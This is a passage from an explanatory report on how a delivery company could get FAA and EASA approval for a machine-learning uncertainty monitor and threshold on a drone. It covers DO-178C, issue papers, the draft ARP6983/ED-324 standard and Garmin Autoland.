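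The difference affects how the company may update its threshold. If an engineer recalculates the threshold every six months from recorded flights, tests it and then installs it, it would fit the first description. A threshold that adjusts itself after each flight, as in the adaptive method described earlier, would look much more like learning AI, even if the neural network never changed. The company would do better to keep the threshold fixed between approved versions.

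The FAA wants to gain early experience on small drones. It suggests that development assurance level D, the second lowest of five, may be appropriate for a small drone's systems if their failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, a failure with that result could be catastrophic, which normally calls for level A. Level D requires less paperwork and verification, but the company still has to show that the drone's crash rate is tolerable.

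The roadmap also lists runtime assurance as a research topic. It describes the common idea of keeping a system's output below a preset threshold, and asks three questions that the company should be ready to answer:

- Did the designer build the evaluation model correctly? Here, that means asking whether the uncertainty score really rises before danger.
- If the backup is guaranteed to be safe, why isn't it the primary system? The company can reply that a drone that only hovers and lands will never deliver a parcel.
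- How confident can anyone be in that guarantee? This is the failure rate of the recovery function, which the company can measure with repeated landings.

### What the FAA has issued since

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) came out in September 2025. It classifies tasks rather than whole aircraft, since one drone may hold its height automatically and still leave the choice of landing site to a pilot. There are four categories:

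| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The delivery drone's obstacle avoidance could fall into either of the last two categories. If the pilot can take the controls and fly around an obstacle, the task is alternative, and the monitor may hand control to the pilot when uncertainty gets too high. If the pilot can only press "hold" or "land", the task is autonomous. Because the pilot can't fly around the obstacle in that case, the FAA expects the automation to identify and carry out appropriate behaviour in "all possible operational conditions". Under Part 108 as proposed, most obstacle avoidance would probably be autonomous.

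A monitor that recognises an unfamiliar scene but has no safe response would not meet that wording, however well the company had chosen the threshold. The framework is a starting point for discussion, not a regulation, and it also says that rigour should match the risk. But it suggests that an FAA reviewer is likely to scrutinise most closely what the drone does in the seconds after an alarm.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies three Overarching Properties, at the strictest assurance level, to a system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need, correctness means that the system does what the specification says, and innocuity means that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA sponsored the work, and most of the researchers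 are at GE companies.

For the delivery company's monitor, intent would cover whether an alarm at the chosen threshold catches enough dangerous situations. Correctness would cover whether the software raises that alarm on time. Innocuity would cover side effects, such as a false alarm that lands the drone on a road. This type of argument makes it harder to present evidence for one property as evidence for another, but it still needs the measured rates. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on three years of research, says it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

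### Why software assurance does not settle the threshold

Airborne software normally has to follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and EASA both accept. Developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones, trace those to the code, and test the code against them. At the stricter levels, they also measure how much of the code the tests exercised, to find parts that don't correspond to any requirement.

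Suppose the drone must hold position within half a second when its score exceeds 0.3. The developer can trace this requirement to a few lines of code and test them with scores of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. If the drone responds correctly each time, the code meets the requirement. But these tests do not check whether 0.3 is the right threshold, so Superialist, the hesitation monitor, could pass them all and still miss as many unsafe flights as it did in simulation.

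Such tests are still necessary. If a programmer fed headings in degrees to a monitor designed for radians, a squared error of 0.01 would come out as about 33, and the alarm would sound on every flight. Good software assurance should catch this, as well as an alarm that arrives late because the processor is busy or a threshold that returns to an old value after an update.

The neural network that computes the score is a bigger problem. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that nobody can trace a network's individual weights to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can give 100% coverage. The FAA reaches the same conclusion in its roadmap. Conventional methods can show that the onboard computer runs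 the trained network faithfully, but they can't trace the network itself to the purpose it serves.

Evidence for the threshold therefore has to come from tests on representative flights, however good the traceability is.

### A neural network that the FAA accepted

When existing guidance doesn't fit a design, the FAA and the applicant can agree on a method in an issue paper, a document written for that project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests efficient altitudes to airline pilots. (Cofer works for Collins.) The function uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that would take too much computing power.

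Collins began with a paper that described the network, the conditions in which it would work, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that set out how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. Collins had deliberately chosen an easy case. The function was at level D and only advised a pilot, who decided whether to follow the advice.

The delivery company could reuse the method but little of the argument. A cruise-level network imitates a known calculation, so engineers can compare its outputs with the correct ones. A drone flying between two buildings often has no single correct path, and no pilot checks its choice before it acts. An issue paper for the drone would have to cover missed detections and recovery in much more detail.

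Project-specific papers also make it hard for applicants to know in advance what the FAA will accept. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a Senate bill that would require the agency to specify when a manufacturer must submit an issue paper and how long certification steps should take. Senators introduced the bill in February 2026, and a committee has since approved an amended version.

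### The joint standard for machine learning

ARP6983, numbered ED-324 in Europe, may eventually provide a common method. SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, and EUROCAE have been writing it since 2019 with companies, universities and authorities. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on neural network hardware, people in the field expect authorities to recognise ARP6983 as a means of compliance. It adds a process for data and training to the existing processes for software and hardware.

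*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to an FAA meeting, outlines the seventh draft of the standard. The standard would apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and to systems up to level C. It treats the trained model and the data processing around it as one "machine learning constituent" with a defined boundary. The constituent's requirements, including those for performance and data quality, come from the system in which it will work.

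The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". For the delivery company, this would mean stating before the final tests how many dangerous situations the monitor may miss at its chosen threshold, then showing that the monitor stays within that limit. The limit has to come from the safety assessment of the particular aircraft, as the committee doesn't supply one.

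The operational design domain specifies the conditions under which that performance applies. A runtime monitor can check whether the drone is still inside the domain, but a system-level assessment has to determine what happens when the drone leaves it. The first edition also won't cover how a pilot should respond to alarms from ten drones, because human factors are outside its scope.

The first edition may not cover the delivery drone. It applies only to supervised learning, in which the developer gives the network the right answer for each training example, and it excludes systems that learn in service. Superialist's autoencoder learned to reconstruct normal headings without labels, so whether it qualifies would depend on how the committee defines supervised learning. A planner trained by reinforcement learning would not be covered until the second edition.

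The schedule has also slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft in early December 2026, with a target of 31 December. Reports with supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by June 2027. Until the standard is published, the company can use the draft to organise its evidence but can't claim compliance with it.

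### How Garmin Autoland limits its decisions

Garmin Autoland is the best-known certified system that makes a major decision without a pilot. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, a passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding. It then picks an airport, alerts air traffic control, flies the approach, lands and stops the engine.

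The designers limited the decision so that engineers could check it. The system chooses from a database of known runways and considers distance, runway length, terrain, weather and fuel. Because it uses conventional software, engineers can trace the rules for choosing a runway to requirements, which they can't do in the same way for a learned planner. The system operates only in an emergency, when there may be nobody able to fly the aircraft and even an imperfect landing is far better than none. A pilot who is well can switch it off.

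Because of this last point, a false alarm does little harm. Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it took over a King Air that had lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and they chose to let it land the aircraft.

The delivery drone's monitor has none of these advantages to the same degree. It has to judge ordinary flights all day, its planner makes thousands of choices that no database lists, and the company can't compare each landing with a near-certain crash. The company could still use the same method by surveying landing places along each route, testing the recovery function at each kind of site, and having simple, traceable software choose one of those places after an alarm, rather than letting the drone land anywhere. That would reduce r and make a false alarm less dangerous.

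### How the US and European demands compare

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe Europe's approach as top-down, with general guidance before the first approvals, and the US approach as bottom-up, with lessons drawn from individual projects. For the delivery drone, the differences look like this:

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the threshold | The company | The company |
| Source of the tolerable crash rate | Agreement with the FAA for the design or operation | The SORA assurance level |
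| Evidence about the aircraft | A safety case for an exemption, or reliability flights and triggered failures for a type certificate | The SORA assessment and, at this risk level, verification of the design |
| Evidence about the AI | Whatever the company and the FAA agree, usually in an issue paper for a certified design | The objectives in EASA's concept papers, as far as EASA applies them to the project |
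| Who approves a later change | The FAA, if the change affects the approved design significantly or breaks a condition of the exemption | EASA for a design it has verified, and the national authority for a significant change to the operation |

The company can use most of the same evidence in the United States and Europe, but it should not assume that approval in one will carry over to the other. A US reliability test doesn't measure the generalisation gap that EASA is interested in, and the company still has to do the FAA's flight tests whatever its European assurance level.

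The FAA and EASA are trying to bring their methods closer together. The FAA says it is working with foreign authorities on common criteria, and both agencies are involved in the joint standard. The committee's plans for 2026 also included a report on human factors in safety-related AI, and it intended to consult both agencies on it. The report may help with cases where one pilot supervises ten drones. As of December 2026, the two agencies do not appear to have a shared limit on decision uncertainty.

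The company may notice the difference most when it makes changes after approval. With a US type certificate, raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.40 would change the approved design, and the FAA might ask the company to repeat some of the reliability flights. Asking at the start for approval of a range of thresholds, as described earlier, could spare the company repeated applications in either place.
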